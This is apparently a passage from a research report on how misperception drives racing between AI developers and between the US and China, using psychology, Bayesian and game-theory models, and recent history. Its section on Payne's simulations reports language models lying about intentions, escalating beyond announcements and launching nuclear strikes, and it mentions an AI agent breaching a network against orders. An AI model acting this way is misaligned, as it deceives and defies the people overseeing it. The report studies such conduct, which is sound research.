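People also tend to explain behaviour by fixed character and neglect the circumstances. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, reports that psychologists have documented this bias well among Americans, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. An American manager may be quicker to conclude that a Chinese laboratory is reckless by nature than to ask what its funders demanded. But considering more causes doesn't necessarily lead people to judge a rival more kindly. Abbe also finds that Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China.

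The error that most sustains a spiral is assuming that one's own good intentions are obvious. Alder's managers know they cut their tests out of fear, and they assume Birch's managers know it too. They see no reason for anyone to fear Alder, so when Birch reacts, they conclude that Birch is hostile. An American company that says it must stay ahead for the sake of democracy could make the same mistake. Its staff may think the statement is reassuring, while a Chinese official may take it as a plan to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

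When both sides make this error, their fears come to resemble each other. Abbe recounts that the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner reported in 1961, after visiting the Soviet Union, that the Soviet picture of America was "curiously similar to our view of them". He called this a mirror image and warned that it could become self-fulfilling. Abbe sees the same pattern today, with Washington and Beijing each describing the other as expansionist and escalatory. The resemblance doesn't prove that both are wrong, since two countries that really were expansionist would also describe each other that way.

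A developer with a comfortable lead may still misread its rivals. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that people who feel their state is powerful perceive more threats, because a sense of power encourages them to trust their gut. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and a large body of Cold War documents. If the finding carries over to AI, the leading developer could be more alarmed than its rivals. Haste may have a similar effect. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer used a time-pressure experiment among other methods and found that intuition leads people towards retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends to lead them towards cooperation. A manager with an hour to respond to a rival's launch may therefore mistake a frightened company for an aggressor.

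### Spirals between rational parties

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed formally what Glaser had argued, that a spiral can occur without anyone being foolish. In his models, published from 1997 onwards, both parties reason perfectly by Bayes' rule and can still end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the version of the security dilemma in Kydd's 2005 book. Each party is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. This report calls the two types "careful" and "reckless" instead.

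| What happens | Payoff to a careful developer | Payoff to a reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −1 | −1 |

With these payoffs, a reckless developer always does better by racing, while a careful one does better by matching its rival. A careful developer's choice therefore depends on what Kydd calls trust, its estimate of the probability that the rival is careful. When trust is low enough, a careful developer races just as a reckless one would. Two careful developers in this position learn nothing about each other's intentions from watching each other race, so their mistrust persists.

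For mistrust to grow as well as persist, each side must also be unsure how frightened the other is. Suppose a reckless developer always shortens its tests, and a careful one does so only when it is afraid. Birch's managers think there is a 20% chance that Alder is reckless, and a 50% chance that Alder would be afraid if it were careful. When they see Alder shorten its tests, their estimate of the chance that it is reckless rises from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. Every figure in this calculation may be correct, but Alder is in fact a careful company that was afraid. Birch now has more reason to shorten its own tests, which will frighten Alder further.

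*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. Mistrust is doubt about what an adversary wants or can do, and misperception is an imperfect view of what it has done. Misunderstanding concerns beliefs about beliefs, such as one developer's doubt about whether its rival is afraid of it. Even when the parties meet repeatedly and learn about each other, the model can still produce spirals, lasting traps and cycles of conflict.

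Unlike a biased observer, a rational one is right on average. Among developers to which Birch's managers correctly assign a 33% chance of recklessness, one in three is reckless. Two careful companies that fall into such a spiral have been unlucky. Observers who make Jervis's errors are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, so they should cause many more needless conflicts. The remedies also differ. Only better information about Alder could stop the rational spiral, and teaching Birch's managers about bias would not help.

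Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, are more pessimistic than Kydd. They hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must therefore act as if a rival were certainly hostile. They consider this prudent because a state that wrongly trusts its neighbour may cease to exist, which is far worse than wasting money on weapons. The argument looks even stronger for AI because a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

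Assuming the worst about a rival makes evidence useless, because a prior of 100% stays at 100% under Bayes' rule whatever the rival does. Yoder and Haynes therefore call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, since a rational state can't ignore a signal that hostile rivals are less likely to send. In AI, groundless suspicion is also much more dangerous than supporters of the prudential argument suppose, because a developer that cuts its tests is more likely to release a system that nobody controls. Alder's managers can sensibly prepare for a reckless Birch while still believing that the chance of one is 22%. But after a year of planning for the worst case, they may start to believe that Birch really is reckless.

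People were more pessimistic than Kydd's model predicts when Yoder and Haynes paired 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, in a two-round game at Purdue University. A computer assigned each player to be benign or hostile and told both players the odds that the other was benign: one in three, one in two or two in three. After the first round, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess. In the second round, two benign players earned a dollar each if they cooperated and 33 cents if they competed. The model predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and first-round stakes. When the odds were one in three, benign pairs ended in conflict 60–80% of the time even at middling first-round stakes, where the model had predicted much more cooperation.

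These players had no history, nationality or ideology to set them against each other, so the result suggests that a low opening estimate alone can do a lot of damage. It doesn't show how AI developers form their estimates, because the experimenters supplied the odds. A chief executive with billions of dollars at stake might also think harder or be more afraid than a student playing for a dollar.

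### Seeing through the rival's eyes

An obvious remedy is to ask Alder's managers to imagine how the situation looks to Birch. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a growing number of scholars and commentators expect this to promote peace and cooperation between states.

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the idea in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They ran parallel survey experiments in which members of the public in the United States and China judged each other. They found the kind of thinking that feeds a security dilemma in both countries, especially among the Chinese participants. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation instead of cooperation. According to the summary in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* listing, perspective taking can backfire when people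 perceive a threat to their identity or goals.

Suppose a manager at Alder already believes that Birch, a rival developer, is reckless. When the manager imagines being in Birch's position and hearing that Alder is slowing down, the manager will imagine a reckless person's response, which would be to speed up. The manager learns nothing new about Birch this way and only works out the consequences of an existing belief. The exercise will therefore calm people who think a rival is frightened and alarm those who think it is predatory.

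Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies on the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the trade between the two countries, their nuclear arsenals, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, which gives some reason to doubt that explaining the security dilemma to AI developers would free them from it.

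The evidence is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) analyses replication data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and finds that perspective-taking reduced the desire to escalate, though mostly not by changing people's views of the security dilemma. Baker (2019), in *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, drew on interviews with former American officials to argue that empathy helped the United States and Iran reduce tensions between 2009 and 2016. The officials made a deliberate, sustained effort to empathise with Iranians they dealt with, whereas a survey participant spends a few minutes imagining a foreigner. The officials may remember their own conduct too favourably, but the contrast still supports Abbe's recommendation of "perspective seeking", in which analysts look for information that could prove their picture of a rival wrong.

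Surveys of the public can't settle how the heads of AI companies would react. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both leaders and ordinary citizens, and concluded in 2022 that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups think. The survey findings therefore have some bearing on officials in Washington and Beijing. They are a poorer guide to two American companies, whose managers share a nationality and may have worked together for years. The surveys also couldn't measure whether respondents had read the other country correctly, since nobody knows for certain what its government intends.

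### Payne's simulated crises

In a simulation, researchers can record what each party expected and compare it with what its rival did next. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then chose an action in private. Both models moved at once, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

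The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions of actions, which Payne scored on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He could then measure how far each forecast missed.

| Model | Average size of error | Average direction of error | Average shortfall when it expected too little escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 172 points |
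| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 135 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 179 points |

Gemini tended to predict more aggression than it encountered, as frightened leaders do in Jervis's account. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake and kept predicting restraint as evidence against it accumulated. A developer could misread a rival in either way, and an adviser who corrected for only one of these errors would make the other worse.

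The most damaging failures came in the 12 games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini noted that its opponent habitually did less than it threatened, and forecast a conventional attack. But GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the simulation then turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini warned that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Payne concludes that the models could correctly identify a danger yet fail to account for it in their forecasts. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with deadlines, largely because its earlier restraint had led its opponents to expect more of the same.

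Some of Jervis's errors also appeared in the simulation. Claude often deliberately escalated further than it had announced, but GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed that an inconsistent rival must have made a mistake. The simulation also randomly replaced some chosen actions with more aggressive ones and notified only the model whose action it had changed. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Each one looked like deliberate escalation to the opponent, just as a rival might see a deliberate attack if one of Birch's AI agents broke into a computer network against orders.

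Recognising a spiral did not reliably stop the models from escalating. In a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and chose to de-escalate. In a game against a copy of itself, it recognised an extremely dangerous spiral but still launched an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that if it backed down, every rival would learn that pressure worked. The two copies rated each other's statements as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended in seven turns. Across the tournament, no model made even a minimal concession.

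Twenty-one games are too few to establish how often any of this would happen, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the other features of the scenarios that had them. He also assigned the models roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and scored the games so that one side won. Human managers might behave quite differently. In earlier work that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

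The simulations bear more directly on developers that ask AI systems for advice about rivals. The Effective Altruism Foundation cautions in its research agenda on conflict and advanced AI that such systems and their operators may not behave like the rational agents of game theory. A model that Alder consulted about Birch could describe every warning sign fluently and accurately and still forecast the wrong action. Alder's managers could test for this by having the model predict a series of Birch's decisions and scoring its predictions, as Payne did. But most of those decisions would come from ordinary months, and the games with deadlines suggest that a rival's past restraint is a poor guide to what it will do when it is about to lose.

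## Have AI rivals misread one another so far?

Payne could check each model's forecast against what its opponent then did. Outside a simulation, the same check requires evidence of what one party believed and what its rival was actually doing. Frontier developers are young and secretive, so few episodes provide much evidence of either. The founding of OpenAI is the best-documented episode.

### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

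On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Since someone would build it, he thought it would be better if someone other than Google did so first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI.

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and Musk feared that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would end up controlling advanced AI. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI opened, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he told his colleagues to raise their pay offers. Altman had earlier warned him that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits to kill the new laboratory. Altman may have been right, but companies routinely bid to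 keep their staff, and OpenAI was itself hiring from Google, so the counteroffers were weak evidence of hostile intent.

DeepMind's founders shared many of the fears about AI that made Musk fear them. Years before OpenAI existed, Shane Legg, one of the three founders, had called AI his top risk for the century. When the founders sold the company to Google, they reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google turned them down.

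Musk was therefore probably wrong about Hassabis's aims. His concern about Google's position was more justified, because the failed negotiations showed that Google would make the final decisions, whatever the scientists wanted. A laboratory with most of the talent and a very rich parent company was worrying whoever controlled it. This episode was closer to a tragic spiral, driven by what a rival could do, than to a simple mistake about character.

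The same suspicion soon spread inside OpenAI. In September 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they all feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most mental work at least as well as people.) He added that it would be a bad idea to adopt a structure that let Musk become the dictator instead. Musk left the board the next year. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left to start Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded his own developer, xAI.

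OpenAI's founders had feared Google as the likely winner of an AI race, but Google had been moving slowly, at least with its products. It had built chatbots but kept them from the public, partly because they made things up and partly to protect its reputation and search business. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a competing product within about ten weeks.

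The founders succeeded by one measure, since no single company controls advanced AI today. But they also helped create a field of competitors around the one laboratory they had feared, and several of these companies are led by former colleagues who no longer trust each other. Nobody knows how fast Google would have moved without a challenger. The emails are also limited evidence, because each side in the lawsuit chose what to show the court, and because fear of DeepMind was a more flattering motive to record than ambition.

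### AlphaGo as an instrument of American power

DeepMind also frightened Chinese military researchers, but for a different reason. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in March 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Musk worried about a private company too powerful for any government to control, while the Chinese researchers associated DeepMind with the American government.

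A 2025 study by Xiao, quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), found that Chinese researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state and treated what private firms could do as "an extension of state capabilities". They were wrong about who controlled DeepMind, which worked in London, had tried to rule out military customers, and was at that time arguing with its parent company about independence. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google decided not to renew it.

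A Chinese officer who assumed in 2016 that Washington could commandeer its AI companies did not yet have good grounds for it, but the assumption has held up better as a forecast. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In the same year, as Patell and Guest note, the Pentagon awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hu Dingkun (2026) gives newer examples in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?"), a column in China's official Science and Technology Daily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and for a time barred all foreigners from using them. Press reports that month said American intelligence was using another Anthropic model for cyberattacks.

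Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials had begun work on the plan before the match, so his defeat can't have been the only cause. But American officials have cited the plan ever since as proof of China's intentions.

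Xiao's finding concerns military researchers, whose job is to look for threats, and does not establish what China's leaders thought. Americans make a similar assumption about Chinese companies. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with "little or no links to China's military". He complains that Washington justifies its export controls by misunderstanding how far China has fused its military and civilian industries. The Chinese state can nevertheless demand cooperation from any company on its territory, much as Washington has begun to do, so a foreign planner can reasonably ask what a government could seize in a crisis, regardless of who owns it now. But the planner would be wrong to assume that the rival already directs every capability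 it could seize.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The belief that China is racing has been influential in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues record that President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that if China got ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

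People who say that China is racing may mean that Chinese companies compete hard at the frontier, that some of those companies' leaders want to build superintelligence, or that the Chinese state plans to build it first and use it to dominate the world. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

Few people dispute that American and Chinese developers are competing. By some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones and often cheaper, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the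 technique. Whichever side is right, copying a leader's product suggests a wish to catch up, but a company with ordinary commercial aims would do the same.

There is also good evidence that some Chinese executives have superintelligence in mind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud customers, so he had computing to sell. But American executives who talk this way also have something to sell, and listeners in Beijing are unlikely to discount their statements for that reason.

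The evidence thins out when it comes to the state. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as though it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. Beijing's main AI policy of 2025, called "AI Plus", set targets for spreading AI through factories, services and government, and set none for reaching superintelligence. Chinese developers have also given away the weights of many of their best models, which is an odd way to pursue a decisive strategic advantage. (It is a sensible way to win customers from behind, and they could stop if they took the lead.)

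Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier interest groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat, profited from hostile policies and exaggerated the danger, though they accept that some of these people believe what they say. The argument about financial interest also applies to those who play down the threat, since American chip makers earn more if Washington thinks China is harmless.

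All of this evidence comes from public behaviour, and a government with a secret programme would try not to reveal it in public. But advanced chips are scarce in China and a computing project of that size would be hard to hide, so the lack of a visible one is some evidence that none exists. That evidence is weaker if the state could take over a company's data centres once superintelligence looked close. On the present record, Americans who think Chinese developers are serious competitors are right. Some Americans also think Beijing is already racing for world domination, but no one has shown this.

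Americans have raced against an imagined lead before. After Sputnik, politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap". In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. Spy satellites then showed that the United States was ahead. A September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and later accounts put the number ready for use at about four. Nikita Khrushchev had contributed to the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States continued its build-up even after the error was corrected, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders knew they were far behind, and in 1962 they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference.

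The parallel with AI is imperfect. Americans in 1960 were wrong about the number of Soviet missiles, and satellite photographs could correct them. China's AI capabilities are real, and anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. If Americans are misjudging something, it is China's purpose in building the models, which satellites cannot photograph. But the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy applies to AI too, and The Cairo Review's essay describes the AI race as one. Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022, Huawei began rebuilding the whole supply chain at home, and by May 2025 Beijing had retaliated with bans on exports of critical minerals. Triolo points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and that he has since become a firm advocate of winning it. Rendall and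 colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that it is racing takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

It is easier for a Chinese analyst to tell whether the United States is racing, because American officials say it is. But the administration that says this has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take these decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

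### How each capital read the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. In the same text, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and called for keeping advanced chips from China. He also wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI on 24 September.

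The next day Trump dismissed the idea. According to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, he spoke of a sick plot against AI and data centres and said that only China would be pleased by it. The state-run Global Times wrote in a commentary that the essay's real purpose was to contain China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing Daily republished the commentary that afternoon as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a headline accusing America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. Trump and the Global Times thus each presented the same proposal as serving the other's country.

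Global Times listed the restrictions it complained about accurately enough: no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment for China, a crackdown on distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft. It also reported that Amodei wanted to open up a lead first and then seek a joint slowdown on conditions. To accept that sequence, Beijing would have to believe that Americans with a wider lead would still want to negotiate, and it has no particular reason to believe that. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the difficulty with the Associated Press, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

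The newspaper went beyond its evidence in treating the essay's concern for safety as a disguise. Someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and the Chinese government would have written much the same essay. In its commentary, the newspaper conceded that AI could slip out of control and that this was a problem for all humanity. Real rivalry therefore explains a good part of the Chinese reaction. The misperception lies in assuming that a rival who fears China cannot also sincerely fear AI.

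China's government was more guarded than its newspapers, though English readers could easily have missed it. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question from Reuters. Xinhua's official English report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), quotes him condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The only context it gives is that American executives had called for slower development, so he seems to be dismissing their worries about AI. In the Chinese text that Guancha printed, his words are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), and the Reuters question also mentions Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. He may well have meant the "China threat". His phrase could cover both, but an American who read only the English would have had little basis for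 concluding that Beijing thought AI risk was nonsense.

When Bloomberg asked for more the following day, Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the sooner governments should strengthen safeguards against losing control of it. He mentioned that Chinese authorities had published a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. He also said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Concern about control extends beyond diplomats, as the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, had recently called for a faster start on a system to manage AI security risks.

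American officials repeatedly raised competition with China. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and Bessent stressed the need to stay ahead. Their argument has some force against a slowdown by American companies alone, but less against a joint one, which Amodei had also asked for. Trump's claim that China would welcome the campaign did not match what Chinese officials and newspapers were saying in public, though a government can denounce the terms of an offer and still privately hope that its rival slows down.

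*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, presents the views of Chinese experts who thought the American argument was for show. Amodei wanted to slow down and Johnson did not, but the experts concluded that both wanted to contain China. They had some basis for this, since both men said that America should stay ahead. But a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down can't both be proof of containment. Hu Dingkun had made a similar argument in July, when he described American limits on releasing powerful models as a way of creating a technology gap in the name of safety, though a Chinese columnist could also have called it reckless if Washington had released the same models without limits.

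The most alarmed Chinese reading predates Amodei's essay. Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times with a large following, wrote on 9 September in *胡锡进：美方是真急了* ("The Americans are really desperate") that Washington was in unprecedented panic. He linked several events from a few days: Bessent's remarks, the distillation accusations, a CIA official's announcement that private Chinese technology firms were now legitimate targets for spying, and a think tank report. Hu said the report urged Washington to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China looked likely to reach AGI first, though he may not have represented it fairly.

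Hu mentioned that Bessent may have been trying to win over Americans who don't want data centres near their homes, and he acknowledged that a think tank does not make policy. He still took the speech and the report as evidence of what the American elite really wanted, attributed it to the nature of imperialism, and told readers to prepare for the most extreme measures. This is the error Jervis described, of mistaking scattered acts by different people for a single plan. The CIA announcement, however, was official policy if Hu reported it correctly, and a Chinese company has good reason to worry about it.

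Some Chinese commentators leave more room for cooperation. In an interview with Suo (2026, *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”*), Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, dismissed American warnings as anxiety and hypocrisy. But he also said China should face the security risks of its own open models and control them through rules and cooperation.

The Chinese evidence is thin, and its sources are less independent of one another than the number of articles suggests. Global Times published the commentary and the experts' views, Hu used to edit it, and Wang gave his interview to its sister website. These outlets write partly to persuade Chinese readers and to put pressure on Washington, so they may exaggerate officials' mild suspicions or leave out strong ones. Guo's two answers are official, but a spokesman's job is to defend a position in public. His answers show that Beijing objected to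 being treated as a threat and was willing to talk about losing control of AI. These sources don't show whether Xi and his advisers privately thought the American executives were frightened, scheming or both.

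## Under what conditions does uncertainty about a rival make racing rational?

A developer that can't tell whether its rival is frightened or scheming still has to decide how fast to go. The decision depends on how likely the rival is to hold back and how bad a wrong guess would be. Game theorists study such decisions by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff. Two of their standard games resemble an AI race.

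In a prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, the hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the others will stay waits for the stag, while one who doubts them goes after a hare. Trust can therefore produce cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because there a player who is certain of the other's restraint still gains by exploiting it.

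### The trust threshold

Suppose the managers of Alder, the careful company in the earlier examples, value the possible outcomes of their rivalry with Birch like this:

| Alder's payoff | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder races** | 3 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If Birch restrains with probability *p*, Alder's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good for Alder as racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2. This minimum probability is Alder's trust threshold.

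The threshold depends on what Alder loses by restraining when Birch races, here 1 − 0 = 1, and what Alder gains by restraining when Birch also restrains, here 4 − 3 = 1. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If restraining alone leaves Alder with −10 instead of 0, the loss grows to 11 and the threshold rises to 11/12, or about 92%. If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, Alder no longer gains anything by matching Birch's restraint. Racing is then worth 1 + 4*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraining at every level of trust, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

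Alder's managers earlier estimated a 78% chance that Birch is careful. If careful developers always show restraint and reckless ones never do, the chance that Birch will show restraint is also 78%.

| Payoff from restraining alone | Payoff from racing alone | Trust threshold | Alder's best choice at 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% | Restrain |
| −1 | 3 | 67% | Restrain |
| −10 | 3 | 92% | Race |
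| 0 | 5 | None | Race |

With a threshold of 92%, Alder races even though its managers think Birch is probably careful and have made no mistake. A mistake can cause a race if the threshold is 67%. When the managers misjudged how often careful companies train in secret, their estimate of the probability that Birch was careful fell to 57%, low enough for Alder to race. With the correct estimate, it would have held back.

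The 78% is also a generous estimate, because a careful developer may race out of fear. If one in five careful developers would do so, the chance that Birch restrains itself drops to about 62%, below the 67% threshold.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

The payoffs above are invented, and advocates and opponents of racing disagree largely about the real ones. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a simple model of them. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either has accelerated, both lose *c* because of the added danger of catastrophe. When only one accelerates, the slower country still comes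 first with probability *x*, where *x* is below one half.

Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − *x*, an advantage worth (1/2 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this advantage is greater than *c*, the loss from a catastrophe, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. Their payoffs also imply a trust threshold, equal to the advantage divided by *c*, above which holding back is rational. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 1/4, so that the advantage is 2. If *c* is 1, no amount of trust justifies holding back. If *c* is 2.5, the threshold is 80%, so trusting a rival at 78% is not quite enough. The threshold falls to 25% if *c* is 8.

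In this model, fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier. But the model also assumes that one accelerating country does all the damage, so a country that joins a racing rival adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as one that future work could change. If a second racer added more than 2 to the cost in the example, slowing down would be the better reply even to a rival that was racing. Two racing projects may well be more dangerous than one, since each would push the other to go faster.

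The countries in the model also agree about the size of the danger, but real developers do not. If Alder's managers rate the danger at 4 and Birch's rate it at 1, Alder is in a stag hunt and Birch is in a prisoner's dilemma. Birch will race however much it trusts Alder, so assurances of goodwill will not change what it does. Birch's managers may be decent people who think the danger is small, but Alder cannot distinguish them from reckless ones.

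Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime, and each country can see what the other is doing. The threat is weaker when AGI seems close, because little time remains to punish a country that accelerates.

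Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two premises of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these premises count against racing for three reasons. A state that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack the rival's project. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers' survival if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

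Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both restrain and 1 to each if both race. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that restrains alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. These two numbers seem to be swapped. With the numbers corrected, restraint has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the rival will restrain is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could keep an agreement even if their ability to verify each other's compliance were far from perfect.

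That figure is low because the payoffs make restraint against a racing rival only slightly worse than a mutual race. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, restraining alone could be disastrous. Changing the payoff for doing so from 0 to −10 raises the threshold to 11/19, or about 58%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race would probably end in war or loss of control anyway, so a state would lose little more by holding back.

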